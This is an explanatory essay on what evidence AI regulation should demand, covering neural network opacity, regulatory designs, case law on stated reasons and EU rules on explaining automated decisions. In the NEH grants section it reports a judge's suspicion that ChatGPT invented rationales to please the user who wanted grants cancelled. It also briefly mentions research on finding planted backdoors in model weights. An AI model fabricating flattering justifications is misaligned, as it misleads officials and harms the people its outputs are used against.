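# Process evidence and outcome evidence in AI regulation

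## Evidence about process and evidence about outcomes

Laws on lending, hiring, medicine and public benefits govern decisions that firms and public bodies now often make with AI systems. The people who write or enforce these laws must decide what evidence a firm needs to provide to prove that its system complies. The firm could show how the decisions turn out, for instance how often they are wrong. It could instead show how it reached one particular decision, or open its files on how it built and tested the system. A firm can do well on any one of these and badly on the others, so the choice of evidence partly determines what the law requires in practice.

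*Outcome evidence* consists of measurements of a system's outputs, such as error rates or approval rates by group. *Process evidence* concerns how those outputs came about and exists at two levels. Decision-level process evidence shows how a firm reached a particular decision, and consists of the reasons the firm stated or a record of the inputs it used. Development-level process evidence shows how the firm designed, trained, tested and managed the system as a whole.

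A hypothetical bank uses a neural network to decide 10,000 loan applications a year. The network receives five facts about each applicant: income, debt, payment history, postcode and time in current job. Group A accounts for 6,000 of the applicants and group B for 4,000, and discrimination law compares how the two groups are treated. Group membership is not an input. The bank approves 3,600 applicants from group A and 2,000 from group B. It tells one rejected applicant that the reason was "short time in current job".

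The approval counts are outcome evidence. The stated reason and a log of the five values the network received for that applicant are decision-level process evidence. The bank's notes on which past loans it used for training and who signed off the finished model are development-level process evidence. In a test report, the error rates are outcome evidence, while the fact that somebody ran the test before launch is development-level process evidence.

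### What people mean by "process"

Much of the argument over whether regulators should look at process or at outcomes goes wrong because people use the word "process" for both levels. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), divides explanations of AI decisions into "process-based" and "outcome-based" ones. Process-based explanations demonstrate good governance across design and use, while outcome-based explanations set out the reasoning behind a particular decision. The bank's "short time in current job" therefore counts as an outcome-based explanation, although it contains no measurement of outcomes and purports to describe how the bank reached its answer.

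The same ambiguity arose in reverse during an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) reports that the auditors took a "process approach" in which they interviewed managers and reviewed sample documents, but did not examine source code, datasets or model outputs in detail. One interviewee remarked, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The paper defends the method by arguing that outsiders can understand a technology through its design and intended goals, even if its workings are opaque. That is a fair defence of development-level evidence, but such evidence would not tell an applicant why the bank had turned her down.

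"Outcome" has a second meaning. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls data protection law and UK financial regulation "outcome-based" because they oblige a firm to achieve a result, while other laws oblige it only to act with care and skill. "Outcome" here describes the firm's duty, and the evidence that the firm met it may well be a document about process. For example, a bank's duty to have a lawful ground for using personal data is a duty to achieve a result, but no error rate could show that the bank had such a ground. Some assessment tools do separate process evidence from outcome evidence, such as the scoring grid in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which has separate columns for each.

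### How a neural network reaches a decision

When a clerk refuses a loan by following a rulebook, the rulebook records how the lender designed its policy, and the rule the clerk applied is the reason for the refusal. Evidence about the policy's design therefore helps explain the individual decision. Evidence about a neural network's design explains less about an individual decision because of how the network calculates.

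The bank's software first turns each application into numbers, say on a scale from 0 to 1. The basic unit of the network, a neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total if it is above zero. Otherwise it passes on zero. For five inputs, a common form of the calculation is

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Many neurons do this side by side in a layer. The next layer treats their results as its own inputs, and a last neuron produces a score. The bank approves applicants whose score clears a cut-off. The cut at zero is essential. Without it, or some other bend in the line, all the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and anybody could read the bank's lending policy off five weights.

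Engineers choose the layout of the network, the data and the *loss*, a formula for how wrong the outputs are, but they do not pick the weights by hand. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), a paper on steering farm machinery, pictures each weight as a knob. A program called an optimiser adjusts every knob to bring the loss down. For the bank, the data would be past loans and the loss would measure how badly the score predicted repayment. Developers need only design this training procedure. They do not need to understand the mechanisms that result, and in almost all cases they do not (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

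Reading a network's finished weights does not yield a set of rules for its decisions. Suppose one neuron has a weight of 0.8 on time in current job, a weight of −0.5 on debt, and zeros elsewhere. An applicant with 0.3 for time in job and 0.2 for debt gives 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14, which the neuron passes on. A second applicant, with the same time in job but 0.9 for debt, gives 0.24 − 0.45 = −0.21, so the neuron passes on zero. A slightly longer time in the job would change the neuron's output for the first applicant, but the second applicant's figure would have to rise above about 0.56 before the output changed. In the next layer, this output may count in favour of the applicant at one point and against at another. The weight of 0.8 therefore does not correspond to any rule of the form "a longer time in the job helps".

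Within any region of applicants for whom the same neurons pass on zero, the score is an ordinary weighted sum, so a complete list of regions and sums would describe the network exactly. That list can be very long, because a single layer of 20 neurons with five inputs can divide the space of applicants into as many as 21,700 regions, each with its own formula that may use all five inputs. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) gives an exact conversion of a network into a decision tree and also shows the drawbacks of simpler rules. On one problem, a more compact method reached over 92% fidelity to the network with half as many rules as an older algorithm, but each rule had more than seven conditions.

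Researchers who extract rules from networks accept this trade-off. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) quotes a definition of the goal as a description that people can understand and that "closely approximates" the network's predictions. If a bank handed over such rules, they would only summarize its network, and they might be wrong about the applicant in front of the court. Designers can instead build the network to be readable. *XNNTab* (2025) does so for tables of data like the bank's, with rules of about two conditions each. Readability evidently depends a good deal on the problem, since explaining a single prediction takes 19 of those rules on average on one dataset and three on another.

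A further difficulty with larger networks is that their parts do not correspond to human concepts. Sharkey and colleagues review findings, mostly from image and language models, that single neurons respond to several unrelated features. They also describe a small network that learned to do clock arithmetic using the Fourier transform, a method from signal processing. Researchers recognised the method only afterwards, and nobody would have guessed it from the network's correct answers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the study of such mechanisms as still largely qualitative.

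Secrecy is only one cause of opacity. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in systems such as credit scoring, separates three causes: a firm or state hides the algorithm, the reader lacks technical training, or machine learning is opaque by nature. A court order can deal with the first and a hired expert with the second. Because of the third, a loan applicant might still not have a reason she could contest, even if the bank published every weight and hired a statistician to explain them to her.

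The idea that weights are unreadable has faced a serious challenge since November 2026. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra, given only the 17,253 weights of a small network, correctly named the video game the network played. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) then gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, all the weights of small image classifiers as text, without tools. The model did accurate arithmetic on the outer layers. But when Ahmed shuffled the order of the output labels on a network trained on a well-known set of photographs, all the model's interpretations of class pairs were wrong, which suggests that it had relied on its memory of the usual order. These were mostly single runs on one model, so they affect how far such readings can be trusted but do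 not refute the original report.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) ran a larger test in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems about small networks and let it write its own analysis programs. It solved all 448 problems whose answers depended only on the weights, such as finding the highest output a network can produce. Of its 243 failures, 228 were on problems that depended on how a trained network behaves on real data, which GPT-6 Astra did not have. This limit matters for the bank because approval rates by group depend on both the network's weights and the 10,000 applications that people sent in. The weights determine what the network would do with any application, but they do not contain those applications.

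Researchers have run the same kind of test on networks much closer to the bank's. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) tests language models as auditors of simulated clinical risk models, the smallest of which has 11 inputs and 105 weights. Part of the task is to find subgroups whose predicted risk differs from what their other characteristics imply. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra with a calculation tool found planted relationships in small clinical networks as well from the predictions as from the weights. An auditor who can run a model of this size may therefore lose little by not seeing inside it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) similarly argue in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders can assess a system against a standard whether or not anyone can explain it, provided they have the records and access they need.

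### Three designs of regulation

Long before AI, regulators dealt with firms whose inner workings they could not fully know. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's activity.

A rule at the acting stage prescribes the means a firm must use. For example, an environmental agency may require factories to install a particular pollution-control technology, and an inspector then checks that the equipment is there and running. The equivalent for the bank would be a ban on using race as an input. The evidence would be the list of inputs in the development file, backed by logs of what the network received in individual cases. Such a rule is easy to check but may not achieve its purpose. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, point out that a model can still learn to discriminate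 through variables that correlate with race, such as postcodes, and that a blunt ban may stop developers from detecting this discrimination.

A rule at the output stage prescribes performance. For example, a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical lets the employer choose how to meet it, and the regulator needs measurements of exposure. A rule for the bank might cap the error rate or limit the gap between the groups' approval rates. Only outcome evidence can show compliance with such rules, and the regulator does not need to know how the network calculates.

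The third design applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to plan and manage its own risks. Coglianese and Lazer's main example is food safety. Under HACCP (Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points), a meat processor must identify the hazards at each step of production, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits, correct any breach and keep records. The US inspection service reviews the plan and the records, and may also take its own samples. This design relies on development-level process evidence. For the bank, that would mean a risk assessment, test plans, monitoring records and proof that somebody acted on them. How much these documents prove depends on what the law requires the firm to do. A Massachusetts law made firms plan reductions in toxic chemicals but didn't oblige them to follow their plans, so even perfect records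 showed only that a firm had planned.

The labels add to the confusion over "process". *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) calls performance rules "outcomes-based" and management rules "process-oriented". A "process-oriented" regulator in this tradition therefore wants the development file and may not care why the bank refused a given applicant.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that prescribing means suits industries whose firms work alike and change slowly, that prescribing performance suits outputs that government can measure easily, and that management rules suit cases where neither condition holds. Coglianese and Crum think AI as a whole calls for management rules, because its uses vary so much and change so fast. They read the EU's AI Act as largely a management regime with some fixed prohibitions and data standards. They make an exception for tools with a narrow task, such as an AI-assisted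 car brake, which can take the same test as any other brake. The bank's network looks more like the brake than like a chatbot, because it does one job and anyone with the records can count its approvals. Its mistakes are harder to count, since the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

Decision-level evidence does not clearly fit any of the three designs. The closest is a rule about means that requires the bank to give reasons. But an inspector who checks for a reason the way he checks for a piece of equipment will learn only that the bank gave one, "short time in current job", and not whether time in the job contributed to the refusal.

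## Reasons for official decisions and what courts can check

Courts have long examined the reasons officials give for their decisions. A person affected by a public body's decision can often seek *judicial review*, in which judges check whether the body made the decision lawfully rather than deciding the matter afresh. Much of that check concerns the *statement of reasons*, the grounds the body gave for its decision. The bank is a private firm, so its refusals generally fall outside judicial review. But suppose a public lending agency uses the same network, refuses the same applicant and gives her the same reason, "short time in current job".

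Judges start with the record, the documents and data the agency had when it decided. They identify the grounds the agency stated at the time and check them against the record and the law. If the agency refused an applicant for having spent too little time in a job, for example, they decide whether the law allows it to consider time in a job and whether the record shows that the applicant's was short. If the grounds fail, the court usually sets the decision aside and sends the matter back to the agency, which may refuse the applicant again if it has better grounds.

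### How American courts review reasons

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. The managers of a utility company had bought preferred shares during its reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company. The SEC said that court-made rules on managers' duties required this. The Supreme Court found that they did not, and it declined to consider whether the SEC could have justified the order on other grounds. The SEC then reached the same result with new reasons, drawn from its own experience of reorganisations, and in 1947 the Court upheld the new decision.

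The *Chenery* rule is meant to keep out *post hoc rationalisation*, a justification made up after the decision rather than its actual ground. A reason in the original decision letter counts, but one that first appears in a lawyer's brief comes too late. This test of timing works tolerably well for people, who need time and a motive to invent a better story, but badly for software. A program can calculate a score, pick a plausible reason from a list and print both in the same letter a second later. That reason would satisfy *Chenery* even if it had nothing to do with the score.

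*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) sets out the tests for whether an agency's stated reasons are adequate. Federal law requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The road safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars because it expected carmakers to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Court sent the decision back because, among other failings, the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court said an agency fails this standard if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a view too implausible to attribute to its expertise.

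A court could apply these tests to the lending agency without opening the network. It would read the statute to see whether time in a job is a permitted factor. It would also check the log of inputs, and would overturn the refusal if the log showed eight years in the job when the refusal letter said "short". It could ask whether the agency had ignored a letter from her employer. But if the log showed eight months, the refusal would pass even if the network would have refused her because of her postcode after ten years in the job. The stated reason would still be relevant and supported by the record.

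Judges rarely look beyond the record to ask what an official was thinking, though in principle they could. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he set maximum fees at the Kansas City stockyards, including how he had studied the file and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said this should not have happened. It reasoned that judges may not be questioned this way about their judgments, and that administrators deserved the same respect.

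*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allowed some exceptions. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a Memphis park without making formal findings, and he defended the approval with affidavits prepared for the lawsuit. The Court dismissed these as post hoc rationalisations and ordered a review of the full record. It added that judges may question officials when no findings explain a decision, but that if findings exist, the challenger must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

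That kind of showing succeeded in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had said he was adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Emails and testimony showed that he had wanted the question since he took office and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Court found that the evidence before him could support adding the question, so the decision passed the ordinary tests, but it sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared contrived. The majority said that an official may have unstated motives alongside a genuine stated one.

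This is as close as ordinary review of reasons comes to verifying an actual cause, and it depended on messages the Secretary's staff had written to each other about what he wanted. No such correspondence exists for a network's score, although there may be plenty about why the agency bought the network.

Rules based on a model's predictions raise a slightly different problem. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, imagines that the US drug regulator trains a model on reports of side effects. The model predicts that drugs with three particular features together are very dangerous to children. Nobody at the agency can explain why, and past data do not confirm it. But the model has predicted side effects well in tests, so the agency requires extra testing for every drug with all three features.

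*Machine Rulemaking* argues that an agency in this position can probably satisfy *State Farm* with "second-order" data, meaning information about how it designed, trained and tested the model. This is mostly development-level process evidence, with some outcome evidence in the form of error rates. The argument is plausible for a general rule, where the question is whether the agency had good grounds to trust a prediction about a class of drugs. It is weaker for a single refusal. Although a low error rate across 10,000 applications is a reason for the agency to use the network, it does not give the applicant a ground for the refusal that she could dispute. *Machine Rulemaking* concedes that formal compliance will sometimes defeat the law's aims of transparency, accountability and rationality, and proposes more public scrutiny of models after a rule is final.

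### The duty to give reasons in Europe

American law requires officials to give reasons mainly because courts need something to review, while EU law imposes the duty directly. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the duty to give reasons in the right to good administration. Article 41 binds the EU's own institutions and agencies, and the EU Court of Justice has applied a similar duty to national authorities when they carry out EU law.

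The Court of Justice requires an institution to state its reasoning clearly enough for the person concerned to understand it and for the Court to review it. The institution need not cover every fact or argument, but it must generally give its reasons together with the decision. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the Court distinguished the complaint that reasons are missing or inadequate, which is a defect of form, from the complaint that they are wrong, which is a defect of substance. "Short time in current job" might well meet the requirement of form but fail on substance. A reason that is adequate in form and factually correct, but played no part in the score, does not fit neatly under either complaint.

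A 2020 case about visas is closer to the situation of an official who relays a computer's answer. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, the Dutch authorities had refused two visas because another member state objected, but the standard form did not identify that state or its reasons. The Court of Justice held that the refusal must name the objecting state and give the specific ground and the essence of its reasons. By analogy, an agency that wrote only "the system declined your application" would not meet its duty to give reasons. The agency may also find that duty harder to meet, because the Dutch officials could ask the objecting state for its reasons, while a computer system may not be able to provide any.

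English common law is narrower. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords confirmed that public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but held that fairness required the Home Secretary to explain to life prisoners how he had set the minimum time they must serve. Many statutes require reasons, and the courts have found other duties to give them at common law. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), for instance, the Supreme Court upheld an order quashing planning permission for a large development in protected countryside, because councillors had rejected their officers' advice without properly explaining why.

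Where the duty to give reasons applies, English courts accept short reasons if people can understand them and they deal with the main points in dispute. The courts also have a rule similar to *Chenery*. In *Ermakov* (1995), Westminster council gave a homeless applicant one reason for refusing him, then gave the court a different one in an affidavit. The Court of Appeal held that later evidence may clarify the original reasons but should not normally replace them. Where no duty applies, a public lender in England might lawfully send the applicant a refusal without reasons, unless a statute or data protection law entitled her to more.

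### Courts and self-learning systems

Two European courts have considered in advance whether judges could still review decisions made by an opaque system. In June 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel, which rules on whether French statutes are constitutional, upheld a law that let public bodies make more individual decisions by algorithm alone (decision 2018-765 DC). It relied on several safeguards. The public body must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If it cannot disclose those features without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The person can also appeal, and the body must then reconsider the decision without relying solely on the algorithm.

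The Conseil also required the body responsible to master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm processed her case. It therefore concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and validation cannot be the sole basis for an individual decision.

This still allows some machine learning in French administration, although people sometimes read it as a ban. The lending network keeps the same weights until an engineer retrains it, so it does not revise its own rules while in use, and a human can validate each new version. The requirement of a detailed and intelligible explanation is harder to meet, because a network with fixed weights can be as difficult to explain as one that changes every night.

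An EU directive requires states to screen air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime, partly by comparing the data with "pre-determined criteria". In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention and review.

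The Court also reasoned more broadly that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a particular passenger, which could deprive people of their right to an effective remedy in court. That concern applies to any opaque model, including one with fixed weights. The Court did not say how far this reasoning extends, and because its judgment interprets one directive, it does not decide what a lending agency may use.

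The Court set out what a remedy requires. An officer must individually check every automated match by non-automated means. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue, even if the authorities do not reveal the criteria at that stage. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program operates. The passenger must also be able to examine them, except where state security prevents it. The Court also considered outcome evidence. In 2018 and 2019, human checks found that at least five of every six people the automated screening identified were false matches. That error rate is a reason for someone to review the matches, but it does not explain why the program selected a particular passenger.

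### The humanities grants ruling

An American court has since dealt with a language model's stated reasons in a real case. In early April 2025 the US government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, declared the terminations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. In it she reconstructs how the government chose which grants to terminate.

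NEH staff had first rated Biden-era grants as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit in the Executive Office of the President, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". For grants that the staff had marked "N/A", he pasted each short description into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked it to begin with yes or no and explain briefly, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

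Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale" in the spreadsheets that the officials used to select grants. The answer was yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and the stated reason was that the project celebrated the architecture and culture of the period. The answer was also yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature. The review marked 1,057 grants as related to DEI.

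The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He objected in an email to Fox that nothing justified cancelling a grant if its rationale showed no DEI component, but he acknowledged that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE staff sent the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

The letter that McMahon reproduces mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. It told grantees that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that they materially failed to comply with the grant terms, and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. But nobody had found that particular grantees had broken their terms. A reader could not have learned from the letter alone how the government chose which grants to terminate.

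The government first produced 27 documents, which revealed no more than the letter, and said they were the complete record. In December 2025 McMahon held that the record was incomplete because it contained no contemporaneous explanation of who had selected the grants or by what criteria. She ordered the government to add to it and allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence. About 3,700 more documents followed, and the material now included the keyword lists and the ChatGPT answers. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald also testified, which is the kind of inquiry *Morgan* discourages. To explain why she needed the fuller record, McMahon relied on *State Farm* and on *Department of Commerce*, which demands "genuine justifications for important decisions".

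McMahon never decided whether the terminations were arbitrary and capricious. Her preliminary ruling in 2025 had found that claim likely to succeed, but only to the extent that it rested on the breach of the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. By 2026, two emergency orders from the Supreme Court had raised doubt about whether such claims about grants belonged in her court or in one that handles contract claims against the government. She left the point open because the plaintiffs won the same relief on other grounds. The case therefore does not establish that a one-line question to a chatbot fails *State Farm*, though it is hard to see how this one could have passed.

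She ruled the terminations unlawful on three grounds. They were *ultra vires* (beyond the officials' legal powers) because Congress had given DOGE no authority over NEH grants. They violated the First Amendment because the government had penalised grantees for views it associated with DEI and for perceived ties to the Biden administration. And they violated the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee because the officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to terminate.

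The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument and treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government also could not point to a single grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. On this reasoning, a public body cannot escape responsibility by showing that it did not understand its software.

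The opinion is less consistent about what the rationales prove. In describing the process, McMahon suspects that ChatGPT may have inferred that the user wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him, which would make them inventions. Later, on equal protection, she writes that in hundreds of cases the rationale "makes clear" that ChatGPT classified a grant solely because it involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait. Here she treats the rationales as a true account of how the model reached its answer. Nobody appears to have tested either reading, for example by resubmitting a description with the reference to race removed.

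The judgment does not depend on why the model produced the label, because there was better evidence about the officials. Fox's search terms named protected groups. When a lawyer asked him why a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, he testified, "It's focused on a singular race." Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. The court could therefore establish that the label led to the termination and that the officials endorsed the basis for it. If the lending agency's network refused applicants with no official involved, a court would have no official like Fox to question about each refusal.

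McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination notices and barred it from ending the grants again on the same or substantially similar grounds. She did not order immediate payment, and the NEH can still act on lawful and individual grounds. The plaintiffs filed a separate appeal in August 2025, after the judge dismissed their claims against the closure of NEH offices and programmes. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) reports that they were still pursuing that appeal, with argument due on 29 May 2026.

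### Machine reasons and human reasons

People disagree about whether a court should care that a model's stated reason may not be its real one. Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations added to an opaque model are often unreliable and can mislead, so developers should build models that people can read directly. On this view, a reason is worth little if it has low *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output.

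In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) disagree, at least about the standard. They point out that human decisions are opaque too. We accept an official's reasons without inspecting her brain, and they see little ground for demanding more of a machine. A court following this approach would ask whether the lending agency's reason is relevant, supported by the file and consistent with the law, as it would for any other agency.

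Psychologists have found much evidence that people misreport their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Although the pairs were identical, 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

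In a 2005 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

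In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to assess a man or a woman for the job of police chief, where the applicant was either well educated or experienced on the streets. Participants tended to rate education as more important when the educated applicant was a man than when she was a woman. Each participant could cite a sensible criterion, so a judge reading one file would have found nothing wrong. The bias disappeared when participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

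People may still sometimes be right about their own reasons. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, argue that the stockings result has a simpler explanation. Shoppers may have looked at the pairs in order and judged the last one slightly better. If so, they were right to say that they chose on quality, and position only affected how good each pair seemed. The experiments also mostly concern quick choices with little at stake, whereas an official may write down her reasons over several days and have a colleague check them. Even so, a well-drafted decision letter may not give the true cause of the decision.

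Courts may still be justified in treating the two kinds of reason differently. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, argue that some situations justify a higher standard of transparency for algorithms, and the cases above suggest some grounds for one. An official who refuses a loan because the applicant has been in a job only a short time commits herself, at least loosely, to treating the next such applicant the same way, whereas a reason that software attaches to one score does not constrain the next score. A misleading explanation routine can also repeat its error in every letter the agency sends.

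The type of legal claim also affects what a court checks. Under *State Farm*, a court mainly asks whether the stated ground is good enough, so a reasonable explanation may pass even if it does not give the actual ground. Discrimination claims often depend on the actual ground, and a plausible letter would be no defence when they do. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), which McMahon cites, a police force had demoted an officer because it wrongly believed he was backing a candidate for mayor. The Supreme Court held that he could sue because the employer's motive mattered, even though its belief was mistaken.

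The restraint in *Morgan* is also hard to apply to a network. The Supreme Court was protecting officials' dignity and freedom to deliberate, and a network has no such interests. Questioning an official about a past decision may yield only another rationalisation, whereas the agency can rerun the network on the applicant's file with ten years in the job instead of eight months and see whether the result is still a refusal.

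## The explanation owed to a person after an automated decision

Judicial review mostly concerns public bodies, but several statutes also require private firms to explain decisions that software made or influenced. These statutes differ in how much the software must have contributed to a decision before the firm owes an explanation, and in who besides the firm can check the explanation it gave the applicant.

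### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to firms and public bodies since 2018. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, EU or national law authorises it, or she explicitly consents. A firm that relies on the contract or her consent must let her request human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. The bank compares a score with a cut-off without human involvement, so Article 22 applies to its refusals.

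If the applicant asks, Article 15(1)(h) requires the *controller*, the body that decides why and how to use her personal data, to tell her that it makes automated decisions of this kind. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences for her. The controller normally has a month to reply. Other articles require firms to provide similar information when they collect the data, but the bank does not have to explain a particular refusal until she asks.

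Lawyers long disagreed about whether "the logic involved" in the GDPR meant the logic of the person's own case or only a general description of the system. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision reached only in its preamble, which is not binding.

It was also unclear how the duty to explain applied when firms divided the work between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender received such a score and refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed it and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the decisions.

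In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court of Justice wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the lender usually cannot explain a score it bought.

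By the same reasoning, the bank could hardly avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer sign whatever its own network recommended. It is less clear whether the article would apply if the officer overturned one refusal in five, because the court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice settled much of the disagreement about "the logic involved" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) rated the customer's credit standing as too low. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that D&B had breached the GDPR by failing to give meaningful information about the logic or adequately explain why it couldn't. When the customer tried to enforce that decision, the administrative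 court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what D&B had to do in practice.

The Vienna court had noticed that the information D&B gave the customer described someone with good credit, yet the actual assessment had led to a refusal over €10 a month. D&B had either described a different calculation or left out whatever mattered in the real one, and the customer could not tell which. The official header of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, therefore lists verifying the accuracy of the information among the subjects of the case.

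The controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment. The description must allow the person to understand which of her data the controller used and how. The word "actually" in effect requires the description to be faithful to the calculation the controller used. This is stricter than American review under *State Farm*, because a plausible account of some other calculation would breach the GDPR even if every fact in it were correct.

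A person subject to an automated decision needs an explanation of her own case that she can follow, so that she can check whether the data were accurate and the firm processed them lawfully. The Court held that a firm does not meet its duty by handing over an algorithm. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that a full description of every step would not be enough either.

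The bank can't easily satisfy both parts of this judgment. A complete account of the network's calculation would be true but unreadable, and a simple principle, such as "a longer time in the job raises the score", might be false for applicants with heavy debts.

As one solution, the Court suggested telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The bank could rerun the network on her file with other values and report, for example, that she would have been approved after 26 months in her job instead of eight. This describes what the network does with her file without requiring a general rule about how time in a job affects lending.

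The weakness of counterfactual statements is that several usually apply to the same decision. The same applicant might also have got the loan with less debt, or with a different postcode. The Court said this kind of information could be appropriate but did not say which changes a firm must report. A bank that mentioned the job but not the postcode would be telling the truth, yet the applicant might misunderstand why it refused her.

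D&B had also invoked trade secrets, and Austrian law, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise them. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A controller that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Someone outside the firm can therefore compare the explanation with the underlying method, even if the applicant cannot.

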